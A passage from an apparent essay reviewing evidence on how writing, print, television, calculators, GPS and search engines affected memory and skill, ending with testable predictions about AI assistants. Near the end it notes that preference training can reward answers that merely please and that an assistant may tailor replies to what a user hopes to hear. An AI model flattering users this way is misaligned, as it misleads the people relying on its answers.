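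The estimate for printing is weaker evidence than it looks because the number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year. Anything else that rose and fell with it across the empire could produce the same pattern. Cities close to a place of publication were no more likely to hold trials than distant ones, perhaps because books travelled easily or because the book mattered less than the timing suggests. Printers may also have been responding to existing demand, although only five of the nine cities that printed the book held trials themselves. The influence of neighbouring cities is easier to believe because it varies from place to place as well as over time. Most likely the book gave officials a theory and a procedure, and they acted once they saw others do so.

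Local legal expertise did not reliably protect people from witch trials. Cities in the Hanseatic League, a trading association, tended to have lawyers who might object to convictions based on hearsay and torture, and the odds of a first trial there were 82% lower than elsewhere. But self-governing cities outside the League tended to have such lawyers too, and free and imperial cities as a group had much higher odds. The League's cities were also farther from the places that printed the *Malleus* and from the wars of religion.

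### American television and test scores

Historians of printing have to reconstruct who read what, but television stations kept exact records of when they began to broadcast. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) used those dates to test whether early viewing harmed American children's minds. Most cities received television between the early 1940s and the mid-1950s. The order in which they received it was partly accidental, because the government stopped issuing licences from September 1948 to April 1952 while it dealt with interference between stations.

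The test scores came from a survey of American schools in 1965 and covered more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12. The sixth graders were born in 1954 and the twelfth graders in 1948. Suppose that one city received television in 1948 and another in 1954. In the early city, pupils in both grades could watch throughout childhood. In the late city only the sixth graders could, because the twelfth graders were already six when broadcasts began. If television harmed small children, the twelfth graders in the late city should have an advantage:

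advantage of going without = (grade 12 − grade 6, late city) − (grade 12 − grade 6, early city)

Subtracting within each city removes lasting differences between the cities, such as better schools, and then subtracting between cities removes differences between the grades. Gentzkow and Shapiro then converted the result into an effect per year of having a television at home. They used only the differences in ownership that came from the date a station opened, because families who chose to buy a set early may have differed in other ways. They also adjusted for larger and richer markets receiving television sooner.

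They found no harm. An extra year of television between the ages of two and six raised average scores in adolescence by about 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero, and they could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03. The estimates were higher for reading (0.06) and general knowledge (0.07) and close to zero for mathematics and spatial reasoning. For comparison, a well-known experimental preschool programme for poor children raised later achievement by about 0.25 standard deviations per year.

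The effect of television varied between homes. Gentzkow and Shapiro used family background to predict how often parents had read to each child. For children near the bottom of that scale, a year of television raised average scores by about 0.09 standard deviations, although the estimate is only marginally significant. For those near the top, the estimated effect was slightly negative but not clearly different from zero. Children also seemed to gain more if English was not the main language at home. Television probably exposed them to more English than they would otherwise have heard.

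Gentzkow and Shapiro also showed why simply comparing pupils who watched a lot of television with pupils who watched a little can mislead. In such comparisons, television looked harmful or beneficial depending on whether they adjusted for parents' education and race or for the family's possessions.

### Entertainment television in Italy

*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) used a similar design in Italy and found lasting harm. Silvio Berlusconi built a commercial network, later called Mediaset, by buying local stations in the early 1980s. Its signal was good enough to reach about half of the population in 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990. Berlusconi did not enter politics until shortly before the 1994 election, so he is unlikely to have chosen the early transmitters with votes in mind.

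Towns with good reception still differed from towns without it, since Mediaset began in richer and more urban areas. Durante and colleagues therefore calculated the signal each town received and the signal it would have received without hills in the way. They compared towns in the same small area that would have had similar signals without the hills. One town might have had Mediaset in 1985 while its neighbour did not, mainly because of a ridge. Before Berlusconi's party existed, signal strength did not predict how such towns voted.

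In 1994 Silvio Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, won about 0.85 percentage points more of the vote in Italian towns for each standard deviation of extra signal they had received in 1985 from Mediaset, his television network. This reflects only about three additional years of Mediaset, because nearly every town had it by 1990. The difference lasted through five elections, until 2008. By 2013 it had disappeared, but the same towns then gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with different policies.

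Surveys showed that the effect came from people who had been under 10 or at least 55 in 1985, the ages at which Italians watched the most television. The researchers also found that the children had lower skills as adults. Among more than 1.3 million military conscripts born between 1973 and 1978, a stronger signal lowered the average test score by only about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, but it raised the share who scored too low to serve by 0.2 percentage points, from a base of 2.4%. In a 2012 survey of adult skills, those who had been under 10 scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and a fifth lower in literacy. These larger figures deserve less weight because the survey covered 4,598 adults, only some of whom had been children at the time, and the literacy result is compatible with no effect.

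The older viewers did no worse on measures of civic engagement, such as interest in politics, but they had become attached to the channels. When Mediaset introduced news programmes in 1991, people who had been 55 or over in 1985 were about 17 percentage points more likely to get their news mainly from Mediaset if they had received a stronger signal early on. Choosing a news programme is not quite the same as trusting it. Their viewing habits changed first, and their political views may have followed because they now heard about politics from a different source, which favoured Berlusconi. Gratitude for the entertainment does not seem to explain their votes, because early viewers did not know more about Berlusconi or think consistently better of him as a person.

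Across all ages, early viewers were also about six points more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote. Durante and colleagues suggest that people with weaker skills and less interest in politics were more open to populist messages, and they show that Berlusconi used simpler language than his rivals. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, propose instead that the programmes promoted particular values. That could explain the votes even if viewers lost no skills, but it would not by itself explain the conscripts' scores.

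### Why the two television studies disagree

Part of the answer is that the studies made different comparisons. The American children without television had none at all, while the Italian children without Mediaset already had RAI, the state broadcaster, which devoted 34% of its airtime to news and 22% to educational programmes. Mediaset devoted 63% to light entertainment and 27% to films, and broadcast for about 16 hours a day, compared with 11 for RAI's channels. So the Italian study measures the effect of adding a lot of entertainment to the television children already had.

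Content can't be the whole explanation, because American children in the 1950s also watched plenty of entertainment. Their favourite programme for several years was the comedy *I Love Lucy*. The activities that television replaced also matter. A 1959 survey compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First graders in that town watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day. Compared with first graders in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes listening to the radio, 33 fewer playing, 20 fewer on reading and films, and 13 fewer sleeping, which adds up to almost exactly their viewing time. Much of the time they gave up was radio listening, another form of broadcast entertainment, so it is not surprising that their schoolwork did not suffer much.

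Nobody has comparable figures for what Italian children gave up to watch Mediaset. If it replaced reading or RAI's educational programmes, the practice account would predict a loss of skill. The studies also differ in the ages at which children watched and the tests they later took, so the contrast between their results doesn't prove that displacement and content were responsible. But it counts against any general claim that television makes people more or less intelligent.

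### How long trust takes to adjust

Printing had existed for about two hundred years before the Royal Society began to register discoveries and have its fellows report on books, and even longer before England had a copyright law. People who bought books in 1500 had few of these protections. Those who eventually provided them usually had their own interests in doing so. Printers wanted a stable market, experimenters wanted credit for their discoveries, and governments wanted to control what people read. The same kinds of authority had also endorsed the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for hunting witches, so looking for official approval did not always make readers safer.

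Broadcasting spread much faster, and Italian viewers did not simply learn to correct for its influence. The oldest early viewers were still voting differently from later viewers years after every town had the same channels. As they died, people who had been children in the 1980s reached voting age and replaced them, which helps explain why the effect on elections lasted so long.

Italy's Constitutional Court ruled in 1981 that private groups could not legally link local stations into national networks, and in October 1984 judges in three cities ordered Mediaset's transmitters confiscated. The prime minister, Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's political sponsor, responded with an emergency decree that allowed national private broadcasting, and parliament later made the decree law.

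## What did calculators, satellite navigation and search engines do to memory and skill?

Calculators, satellite navigation and search engines each do a job that people would otherwise do in their heads, so researchers can test people on the same task with and without the tool. This makes the effects of these tools easier to measure than those of television, which gave people a new way to spend their time.

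### Calculators in mathematics lessons

In 1974, when the main association of American mathematics teachers encouraged schools to use calculators, a basic one cost nearly $50. Prices soon fell, but in the early 1980s fewer than 20% of elementary school teachers let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons, according to *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000).

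*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) compares two meta-analyses of calculator use, from 1986 and 2003, which pooled the results of 133 studies between them. On tests without calculators, pupils who had used them in lessons calculated slightly better than other pupils in the older analysis (by 0.14 standard deviations) and equally well in the newer one (−0.02). On tests that allowed calculators, they were ahead by 0.64 standard deviations in the older analysis and 0.41 in the newer one. Using calculators in lessons therefore had a sizeable effect on how well pupils did with a calculator and almost none on how well they did without one, a distinction that Salomon and his colleagues described as effects *with* and effects *of* a tool.

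Some pupils did worse after using calculators. In the older analysis, calculator users in grade 4 (aged nine or ten) did worse than their classmates when tested without a calculator (−0.15). Ellington's dissertation, a forerunner of the 2003 analysis, found that low-ability pupils got better at pencil-and-paper computation after using calculators (0.30). But pupils who used graphing calculators got worse at it (−0.27), although two more studies with no effect would make that result statistically insignificant.

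Most of the studies tested pupils as soon as the lessons ended, so they are poor evidence of lasting effects. Ellington found only four results from later tests taken without calculators. All four were slightly worse for the pupils who had used calculators in the lessons, by 0.14 on average, but chance could easily explain an average based on so few results.

How teachers use calculators seems to matter more than whether they allow them. In one English project, primary school children had calculators throughout, but their teachers also taught them to work out sums mentally by breaking numbers apart, and expected them to decide when they needed a calculator. Hogden and colleagues report that these children later understood arithmetic better and used calculators less than children from other schools. The other schools had drilled children in rapid mental sums, which taught them to answer quickly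 or give up. Another English study found lower attainment among pupils who rarely used calculators and those who used them most days, though that comparison can't establish that the calculators were responsible.

The pupils in all these studies were still having mathematics lessons. The practice account therefore predicts little loss, because calculators had not displaced their practice. An adult who stops doing sums altogether no longer gets that practice, but neither meta-analysis covered adults.

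### Satellite navigation and the sense of place

Drivers who use satellite navigation have no teacher making them practise without it. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes. In one maze, twelve paths led from a central platform into a landscape with mountains, trees and pyramids. The drivers saw the paths in pairs and had to learn which path in each pair led to an object. They could learn where the object was, for example a bit to the right of the pyramids, or just learn to go left when they saw the pyramids. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Drivers who had learned the locations could still find the objects, but those who had only learned which way to turn tended to go wrong.

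Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did somewhat worse when the pairs first changed (a correlation of −0.22, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). In a second maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps (−0.22). These correlations are weak, and people who were already bad at finding their way may have used GPS more.

Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more at drawing maps (−0.52) and at one stage of the first maze (−0.68), but in a group this small, one or two unusual drivers can change such figures a lot. The follow-up compared two measures of GPS use with 11 measures of navigation, and only seven of the 22 comparisons showed a clear relationship.

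Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS caused the decline. Their evidence is that heavy users rated their own sense of direction no lower than light users did. This doesn't rule out the possibility that weaker navigators chose to use GPS more, because people's ratings did not reliably match their performance. In the second maze, the ratings had no clear relationship with performance, and in the first, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse after the pairs changed.

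Other studies found equally weak relationships. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, pooled 18 studies and found that GPS use was associated with slightly poorer knowledge of the surroundings (−0.18) and a lower self-rated sense of direction (−0.25), but had no clear link to how well people reached their destinations (0.07). They judged only 30% of the studies they reviewed to have a low risk of bias. They also suggested that weaker navigators may be more prone to rely on a device, as quoted in PsyPost's *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*.

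Experiments avoid this problem if researchers randomly assign who gets GPS, but only some of those that Miola and colleagues reviewed did so, and the results conflict. Of six experiments that measured how well people learned a place, two found that GPS users learned less, two found that they did better on at least one measure, and two found no difference. In one of the experiments where GPS users learned less, they made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or a compass but learned less about the layout, which can leave them less able to repeat the journey alone.

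This is still different from losing the ability to learn new places. One experiment tested people after three months and found that GPS users were no worse than others at estimating directions or finding their way. However, Miola and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high. Two more recent studies are also evidence against a general decline. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) found no link between relying on GPS and navigation performance. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that healthy older people who depended on GPS more rated their sense of direction lower, but did no worse on objective tests. These participants had probably learned to find their way long before they owned a GPS, so the result may not apply to people who grew up with one.

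### The Google effect: four experiments

The psychologist Betsy Sparrow was watching the 1944 film *Gaslight* when she recognised the actress playing the maid, Angela Lansbury, but could not remember her name. She looked it up on her phone. According to *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated*, an article from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, this prompted her research on what people now call the Google effect, the tendency to forget information that they expect to be able to look up. In 2011, she published four experiments on it with Daniel Wegner, who had introduced the idea of transactive memory, and Jenny Liu.

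The first experiment tested whether people think of computers when they don't know an answer. Students answered easy or hard trivia questions, then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to show the colour. People usually respond more slowly when a word's meaning distracts them. After hard questions, the students took an average of 712 milliseconds for computer words such as "browser" and 591 for other words. After easy questions, the difference was smaller, with averages of 603 and 559 milliseconds. The researchers concluded that not knowing something makes people think of computers.

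In the second experiment, people read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. People who expected the statements to be erased later recalled about 30% of them, while those who expected them to be saved recalled about 20%. The researchers had also told half of each group to try to remember the statements, but this instruction made no significant difference.

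In the third experiment, each person typed statements and, after each one, saw a message that the computer had saved it, saved it in a named folder, or erased it. Later, people judged whether statements were exactly as they had read them or slightly altered. They were right for 93% of the erased statements, and for 88% and 85% of the two kinds of saved ones. They were better at remembering that a statement had been saved than that one had been erased, but for statements saved in a named folder, they picked the right folder only 23% of the time.

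The last experiment compared memory for facts with memory for where to find them. The computer saved each statement in one of a few folders with generic names such as "Facts" or "Items". People recalled 23% of the statements but 49% of the folders. They remembered the folder but not the statement in 30% of cases, and the statement but not the folder in only 11%.

This looks like transactive memory, with a computer in place of a well-informed spouse, but the test made folders easier to recall than statements. When people had to name a folder, the question reminded them of the statement ("the statement about the ostrich"), whereas they had to recall the statements without a reminder. There were also far fewer folder names than statements. Sparrow and her colleagues acknowledged both problems and called the evidence preliminary.

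### The experiment that failed to replicate

In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published an attempt to repeat 21 social science experiments from the journals *Science* and *Nature*, including the first of the four, the one with the coloured words. For that experiment, they tested 104 people, then 130 more. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a public record of replications, reports that the pooled result went in the same direction as the original. But if there were no real effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 45% of the time.

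Sparrow objected that the new version differed from hers. She had made people memorise a new six-digit number before every coloured word, while Camerer's team gave them one number for a whole block of words and showed each word more than once. She had also run her experiment in 2006, so some of the computer words were out of date when Camerer's team repeated it. The team had asked the original researchers about the design but received no materials or comments, so they had to decide some of these details themselves.

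Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, repeated the experiment in Germany and addressed each of these objections. He replaced the old computer words with ones such as "WhatsApp" and "hotspot", after checking that they made people think of the internet. He showed each word once and gave a new number every time. After hard questions, the 89 people in his main analysis took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to respond to other words, so there was no sign that the internet words distracted them. His data were about five times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did. Yet 73% of those who answered a question about their habits said they would normally look up a hard question online.

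Hesselmann also found problems in the original paper, which gives the number of students as both 46 and 69. Its main comparison between hard and easy questions used only four of the words, Google and Yahoo against Target and Nike, and each student responded to each word only once after each set of questions. Reaction times vary so much that a comparison based on a few chosen words can easily show a difference by chance.

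### Does saving a fact make people forget it?

The failures concern only the experiment with coloured words. The other three experiments measured what people remembered, and people could well forget facts that a computer has saved even if they don't think of Google when they can't answer a question.

Attempts to repeat those memory results have also had mixed success. McGill OSS describes a 2021 attempt at the University of California, Santa Cruz, to repeat the comparison between saved and erased statements. The researchers found the same result only when participants had first done a practice run that showed them the computer really did save their work. The second experiment in the original study had no practice run, so it is unclear why its participants showed the effect.

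The condition makes sense. A husband who has seen his wife forget birthdays will probably try to remember them himself, and people with no reason to trust a computer's storage may do the same. If so, people rely on a device to store facts when experience has shown it to be dependable. This claim is narrower than the original but easier to believe.

Even a perfect replication would not show that search engines weaken memory. The participants typed trivia statements into a computer and never searched the web. Those who forgot more believed the computer would save the statements, and they might have remembered them as well as the others did if they had expected it to erase them. None of the experiments tested whether years of searching make people worse at learning things they want to remember.

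Newspapers have gone further and written about "digital amnesia". McGill OSS traces the term to Kaspersky Lab, a cybersecurity firm. The firm had commissioned surveys asking people whether they used their phones as a kind of memory and whether they had antivirus software. Kaspersky, which sold such software, warned that people who did not protect their devices could lose their memories.

### Looking things up becomes a habit

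A change in habit is easier to show. Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin had people answer hard trivia questions, some using Google and others from memory. Everyone then answered easier questions using either method. Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Offloading* reports that people who had used Google for the hard questions were more likely to use it for the easy ones, and spent less time trying to remember before they did. 30% of them did not try to answer even one easy question from memory.

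Storm and his colleagues found this in three experiments. The habit is sensible for trivia, because the people who used Google got more answers right. Any harm would come later, because people who stop trying to recall things lose practice and a chance to find out what they know.

A few minutes of trivia can't show how long such a habit lasts. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) describes another experiment, in which people trained in searching the internet afterwards had a stronger impulse to use a search engine when they met an unfamiliar question. But researchers had asked these people to search. Outside a laboratory, people choose when to search, and their choice may depend on how much the answer matters to them.

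### What the 2024 meta-analysis adds

Gong and Yang pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with almost 31,000 participants, and found a moderate Google effect overall. The average is hard to interpret because the studies measured such different things. One category combined Sparrow's work with a study of how having a smartphone nearby affects working memory and another of phone-based memory training for older people. A second category included a comparison of reading on screen and on paper. The individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, and an effect of 4.38 would be extraordinary in any field of psychology.

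The paper has other weaknesses. Gong and Yang left out unpublished studies, which are more likely to have found no effect, and checked for this bias only by looking at whether a plot of the results was roughly symmetrical. They conclude that the effect is stronger on phones than on computers and weaker in people who already know a lot, but show no analysis of either. They also conclude from a negative coefficient that North Americans are more susceptible, though it should mean the opposite, since they use positive numbers for a stronger Google effect.

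### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

Thamus complained in the *Phaedrus* that readers would believe they knew things they did not. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil tested a modern version of this complaint in *Searching for Explanations* (2015). They asked some people to look up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and others to answer without the internet. Those who had searched then rated themselves better able to answer questions on unrelated subjects than those who had not.

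The act of searching itself seems to raise people's opinion of what they know. In another experiment, the researchers tested whether the searchers felt well informed only because they had just read something informative. They gave the comparison group the same explanations to read without searching, and the searchers still rated themselves higher. The searchers did so even when the search engine had returned nothing useful.

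Adrian Ward reached a similar conclusion in *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021), a report of eight experiments. People who had answered general knowledge questions with Google were more confident in their own memory than people who had answered unaided. They also wrongly expected to do better on a later test without the internet. Ward suggests that speed partly explains this. A search engine often supplies the answer before people notice that they don't know it, whereas someone who has to walk to a library knows where the answer came from.

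Gong and Yang's pooled figures only partly agree with Fisher's experiments. Studies of people's confidence in their own memory and intelligence averaged a large effect of 0.91 standard deviations, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.59. Gong and Yang put Fisher's experiments in two other categories, and the plausible range for each includes zero. The best evidence is still the experiments themselves, but they measured confidence within minutes of a search, so they can't show whether people who search every day become generally overconfident or learn to discount the confidence they feel after searching.

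### How well the evidence supports each claim

In the table, "firm" means that repeated studies agree within the stated limits. "Contested" means that good studies disagree or that another explanation fits equally well. "Unsupported" means that tests did not support the claim or that nobody has tested it.

| Claim | Standing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculators in lessons do not generally harm pupils' unaided arithmetic in the short term | Firm | Two large meta-analyses agree, with an exception at about age nine |
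| Looking up some answers makes people readier to look up the next ones | Firm within a single session | Three experiments agree |
| Searching the web makes people overrate what they know | Firm for the minutes after a search | Two research teams found it in many experiments |
| People remember less of what a computer has saved | Contested | A later test found it only when people had seen that the saving worked |
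| People remember where to find a fact better than the fact itself | Contested | The original test gave people more help with the folders |
| Following GPS directions makes people learn less about a place | Contested | Experiments point in different directions |
| Years of GPS use weaken the ability to navigate | Contested | Poor navigators may use GPS more, and the three-year follow-up had 13 people |
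| Hard questions automatically make people think of the internet | Unsupported | Two replication attempts found no clear effect |
| Search engines have weakened people's memories in general | Unsupported | None of these experiments tested memory after years of searching |

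## What does this history predict about a machine that answers back?

Researchers have watched people use search engines for a few minutes at a time, and historians can follow writing over centuries. Neither record shows what years of conversation with an AI assistant will do, but together they suggest the five predictions below. Almost any later change in how people think could seem to confirm a vague prediction, so each comes with an observation that would refute it.

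1. People will get worse at the skills an assistant takes over and better at those they exercise by using it, and their thinking in general will change little. Vai readers were better than their neighbours at explaining a game to a stranger but no better at sorting or logic, and pupils who used calculators mostly kept their arithmetic while their lessons continued. So someone who has an assistant draft every letter should, after some months, write worse letters alone but read a map as well as before. If the letters are as good as ever, or the map-reading suffers too, the prediction is wrong. Researchers have to name the displaced skill before the test, because afterwards anyone can find a skill that declined and say that the assistant had displaced it. Very broad use makes the test harder, since someone who hands over nearly every kind of mental work might get worse at nearly everything.

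2. People who work with an assistant will overrate what they know. Thamus expected this of readers, and people who have just searched the web do it for at least a few minutes. To test it, researchers can ask people how well they will do without the assistant and then give them the test. Suppose that assistant users expect 8 right answers out of 10 and get 5, while people who studied without one expect 7 and get 6. The users overshoot by 3 and the others by 1, so the assistant accounts for a difference of 2. A difference close to zero would refute the prediction. If the difference appeared in beginners but vanished after a year of use, the effect would be real but temporary.

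3. People will judge the assistant more than the sources behind its answers, and institutions that vouch for those answers will arrive late. Older Italians who had grown attached to Berlusconi's channels later got their news there, and printing was about two centuries old before the Royal Society asked fellows to report on new books. Researchers could give people the same answer through an assistant they like and through one they have never used, and vary the quality of the source it cites. If only the source affects what people believe, the claim about judgement is wrong. The claim about institutions needs a deadline, or it can never fail. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. If most users routinely rely on independent checks of assistants' answers by the end of 2032, the institutions will have come early by historical standards.

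4. How people use an assistant will matter more than whether they use one. English children who always had calculators, but whose teachers also taught them mental methods, ended up using calculators less than other children. Fortune (2026) recalls that the *Phaedrus* calls writing a *pharmakon*, a remedy or a poison depending on how someone administers it. An experiment with AI points the same way, since people spotted faulty logic more accurately when feedback came as questions than as explanations, according to *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026). To test the prediction, researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that gives answers, an assistant that gives hints, or no assistant. It fails if the two groups with assistants resemble each other more than either resembles the group without one.

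5. People who consult the same sources will come to say and think more similar things. The precedent is weakest here. Later witch-hunting manuals borrowed from the *Malleus*, and printed histories repeated the story about Coster for two centuries. But print also gave readers rival books to compare, and it would be hard to show that opinion in 1600 was more uniform than in 1400. The prediction fails if people who share an assistant produce ideas and wording as varied as those of people who work without one. Wording and belief need separate tests, because two people can use the same phrase in support of opposite views.

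### What an assistant does that a book cannot

Socrates complained that a written text can't answer a reader's questions. Elay Shech, a philosopher who teaches the *Phaedrus*, argues in an essay for the John Templeton Foundation that language models largely answer this complaint, because a user can ask one for reasons and sources and challenge its argument. He suggests that students use one as a Socratic partner to test their views and expose their blind spots. A reader who is stuck on a difficult page can also ask an assistant to explain it instead of guessing what it means.

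Shech's own account of Plato suggests a drawback to assistants. Following his former teacher David Roochnik, he thinks Plato deliberately gave Socrates some mediocre arguments, so that some readers would be satisfied while more philosophical ones would object and dig deeper. Readers of a book have to do that digging themselves, but an assistant will do it for anyone who asks, including those who most need the practice. Socrates also asked the questions himself, whereas people usually bring their own questions to an assistant and seldom ask about gaps in their knowledge they haven't noticed.

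An assistant can also fit its explanation to the pupil, as Socrates wanted a teacher to do. It can explain the benefits of a statin differently to a pharmacist and to a frightened patient. But it can just as easily fit its reply to what the user hopes to hear. Two neighbours who read the same newspaper article can argue about it, but if each asks an assistant instead, they may read different claims without knowing it.

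An assistant also has no fixed text, since it composes each answer on demand. *An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era* (Varshney, 2025) compares this with how Lord's Yugoslav singers composed. A singer's whole audience heard the same performance, though, while an assistant's answer often has only one reader. Many readers had the chance to catch the misprint in the king's Bible, but a wrong answer in a private conversation may never appear again in the same words. But a developer who learns of a mistake can change the model for all its users, which no printer could do for books already sold.

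An assistant's answers also have no named author. Becker (2026), in *Truth, text, and technology*, argues that language models cause a deeper problem than misinformation by disrupting the relationship that citizens and institutions carry on through texts. She thinks democracy under the rule of law depends on that relationship. A tax office, for instance, takes responsibility for its own guidance, but nobody takes responsibility in the same way for an assistant's summary of it. An article on student writing in Social Research's *WRITING IN THE 21ST CENTURY* (2026) goes further and claims that AI circumvents all the safeguards of authority that academia has established. That seems too strong, since an assistant that searches the web can link to its sources, though links protect only the readers who open them.

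Preference training, in which raters' preferences shape a model's answers on many subjects, may be the largest break with the past. It probably removes much obscure and unhelpful writing, but it can also reward answers that merely please. Printers and broadcasters also gave audiences what they liked, but a broadcaster chose programmes for millions of people at once, whereas a model can adapt its replies to one person's views. No older medium offers a close precedent for the training or for these personal replies. The history is therefore a better guide to how assistants may affect people's skills, which depend on what work they stop doing, than to how assistants may affect their beliefs.

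### Is talking to an assistant a return to speech?

Because an assistant converses, some writers look for a precedent in speech instead of books. Ong used the term *primary orality* for cultures that know nothing of writing, and *secondary orality* for the speech of radio and television, which grows out of highly literate cultures. He insisted that the two differ, and wrote that secondary orality needs writing and print, and increasingly computers, to exist.

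Several prominent commentators now cite Ong to warn that people online are returning to a pre-literate way of thinking. Marz objects in *The Return to Orality* that this ignores the main point of Ong's work. In a 1996 interview, Ong pointed out that online text is not directly oral because people take it in by eye, and he suggested calling it "secondary literacy". Neither that term nor Ong's "secondary orality" fits assistants well, because developers train them on writing but they take turns like a speaker. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) concludes that even spoken exchanges with AI are neither secondary orality in Ong's sense nor a simple return to life before writing.

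The theory suggests that habits of detached analysis will weaken if talking to an assistant counts as speech, but grow stronger if it counts as writing. In *Oral Residue*, the media scholar Hagood quotes one enthusiast's remark that the theory "explains 99% of everything" and the journalist Derek Thompson's suggestion that an age of AI might be "the revenge of literacy". Hagood complains that the theory can explain so much only because its users don't ground it in historical detail or evidence.

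Kevin Munger, a computational social scientist who is sympathetic to the idea of a new oral culture, admits that almost no evidence for it meets his field's standards. He adds that the demand for such evidence itself belongs to literary culture. If so, no study could count against the theory, which is a good reason not to rely on it. Experiments can still test the narrower question of whether people develop ideas differently when they talk than when they type. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), one early comparison, found that talking was associated with more varied ideas.

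### What scholars now take from the *Phaedrus*

The story of Theuth and Thamus is so familiar that some media theorists treat it as the origin myth of media criticism, as Sutherland (2022) observes in *Plato's Prescription*. People who think fears about AI are exaggerated also cite it as an early example of moral panic. Ess (2026) writes in *new chapter on the Phaedrus, new media technologies, analogies for AI* that this use dates only from about 2012 and is "deeply mistaken". Ess reads the dialogue as a story about growing up, in which people learn the strengths and limits of both speech and writing so that they can use each where it helps them live wisely. His reading fits Plato's choice to write the dialogue down. On this reading, the question about AI would be which tasks to give it.

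An essay on Socrates in the same issue of Social Research likewise warns against reducing his case against writing to a worry about forgetfulness. It recommends using his argument as a "template for anticipating the epistemic effects of technological disruption", meaning effects on what people know and how they know it. Later evidence supports that advice, since Thamus's prediction that people would seem wiser than they are has held up rather better than his prediction about memory, which has done badly.

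Schliesser (2026), in *On The Governance of LLMs, and The University (of Chicago)*, is more interested in who gets to judge an invention, since in the story the king, not the inventor, decides whether letters should circulate. He was responding to the University of Chicago's announcement that it would give all its students, faculty and staff access to Claude. He thought the university's president sounded more like Theuth, the inventor, than like the king. But he concedes that the university was setting up an elaborate system for governing AI, and that real rulers can't foresee harms as well as the king in the story.

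Schliesser finds two social harms in the king's reply, confusing reports with facts and boasting. Writing makes bureaucracy possible, and an official who reads a report may forget that knowing its contents is different from knowing the facts it describes. Even if people who hand work to a machine do achieve more, he thinks their self-satisfaction can unsettle a community and make them unwilling to hear about problems. Researchers could test in an office whether people confuse reports with facts, which is close to prediction 2. It is harder to see what evidence would count against the claim about boasting.

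### The objection that people always panic

Ess may be right that the *Phaedrus* is a poor example of a panic, but real panics have been common enough to cast doubt on any prediction of harm. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) shows that later fears about television, video games and social media closely resembled hers. The public becomes alarmed, and politicians take up the cause but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they start almost from nothing, and before they finish, the public is worrying about a newer technology.

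Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, apply this objection to AI and urge policymakers to delay new laws until the hysteria passes. Familiarity seems to affect how dangerous a technology looks. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young. It also notes that critics once accused novels of wasting young minds, while people now complain that the young read too little.

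Only a handful of media have spread on this scale, which makes matters worse. Someone looking for a precedent can pick American television, which did no detectable harm to children's test scores, or Italian television, which did some. Orben herself says that the past is often too different from the future to predict what a new technology will do. This is a serious objection to treating the five predictions as findings, but they can still be tested.

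The end of a panic also doesn't show that the fear was mistaken. According to Orben, people usually stop worrying about a technology because a newer one has arrived, whatever researchers have found. The Italian test scores and the fate of Lord's singers suggest that some old fears were partly right. Societies that adapted well often had to work at it, as teachers did when they taught mental arithmetic alongside the calculator.

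Waiting for proof has a drawback too. Orben quotes Collingridge's argument, from his 1980 book on the control of technology, that by the time a technology's harms become apparent, so much else has adjusted to it that control is "difficult, expensive and slow". Her example is Britain's attempt to check the ages of people who visit pornographic websites. Doing so at this stage of the internet would require databases of highly sensitive personal information.

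She therefore wants researchers to produce useful evidence sooner by studying a particular use instead of a whole technology, specifying the people and period they mean, reporting the size of the effect, and considering which way the causation runs. Stated that way, prediction 1 might be that university students who have an assistant draft their essays for a term will then score at least 0.2 standard deviations lower on an unaided essay than students randomly assigned to draft their own.

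## Do people reason worse on their own after working with an AI assistant?

In most experiments on this question, researchers give some people an assistant for a few minutes or a few lessons, take it away, and compare their unaided performance with that of people who worked alone throughout. In several of these experiments, the people who had used an assistant did worse, and how much worse depended a good deal on how they used it. The comparison is nearly always with people who spent the same time practising, so a worse result may mean only that the assistant users learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had.

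### Taking the assistant away without warning

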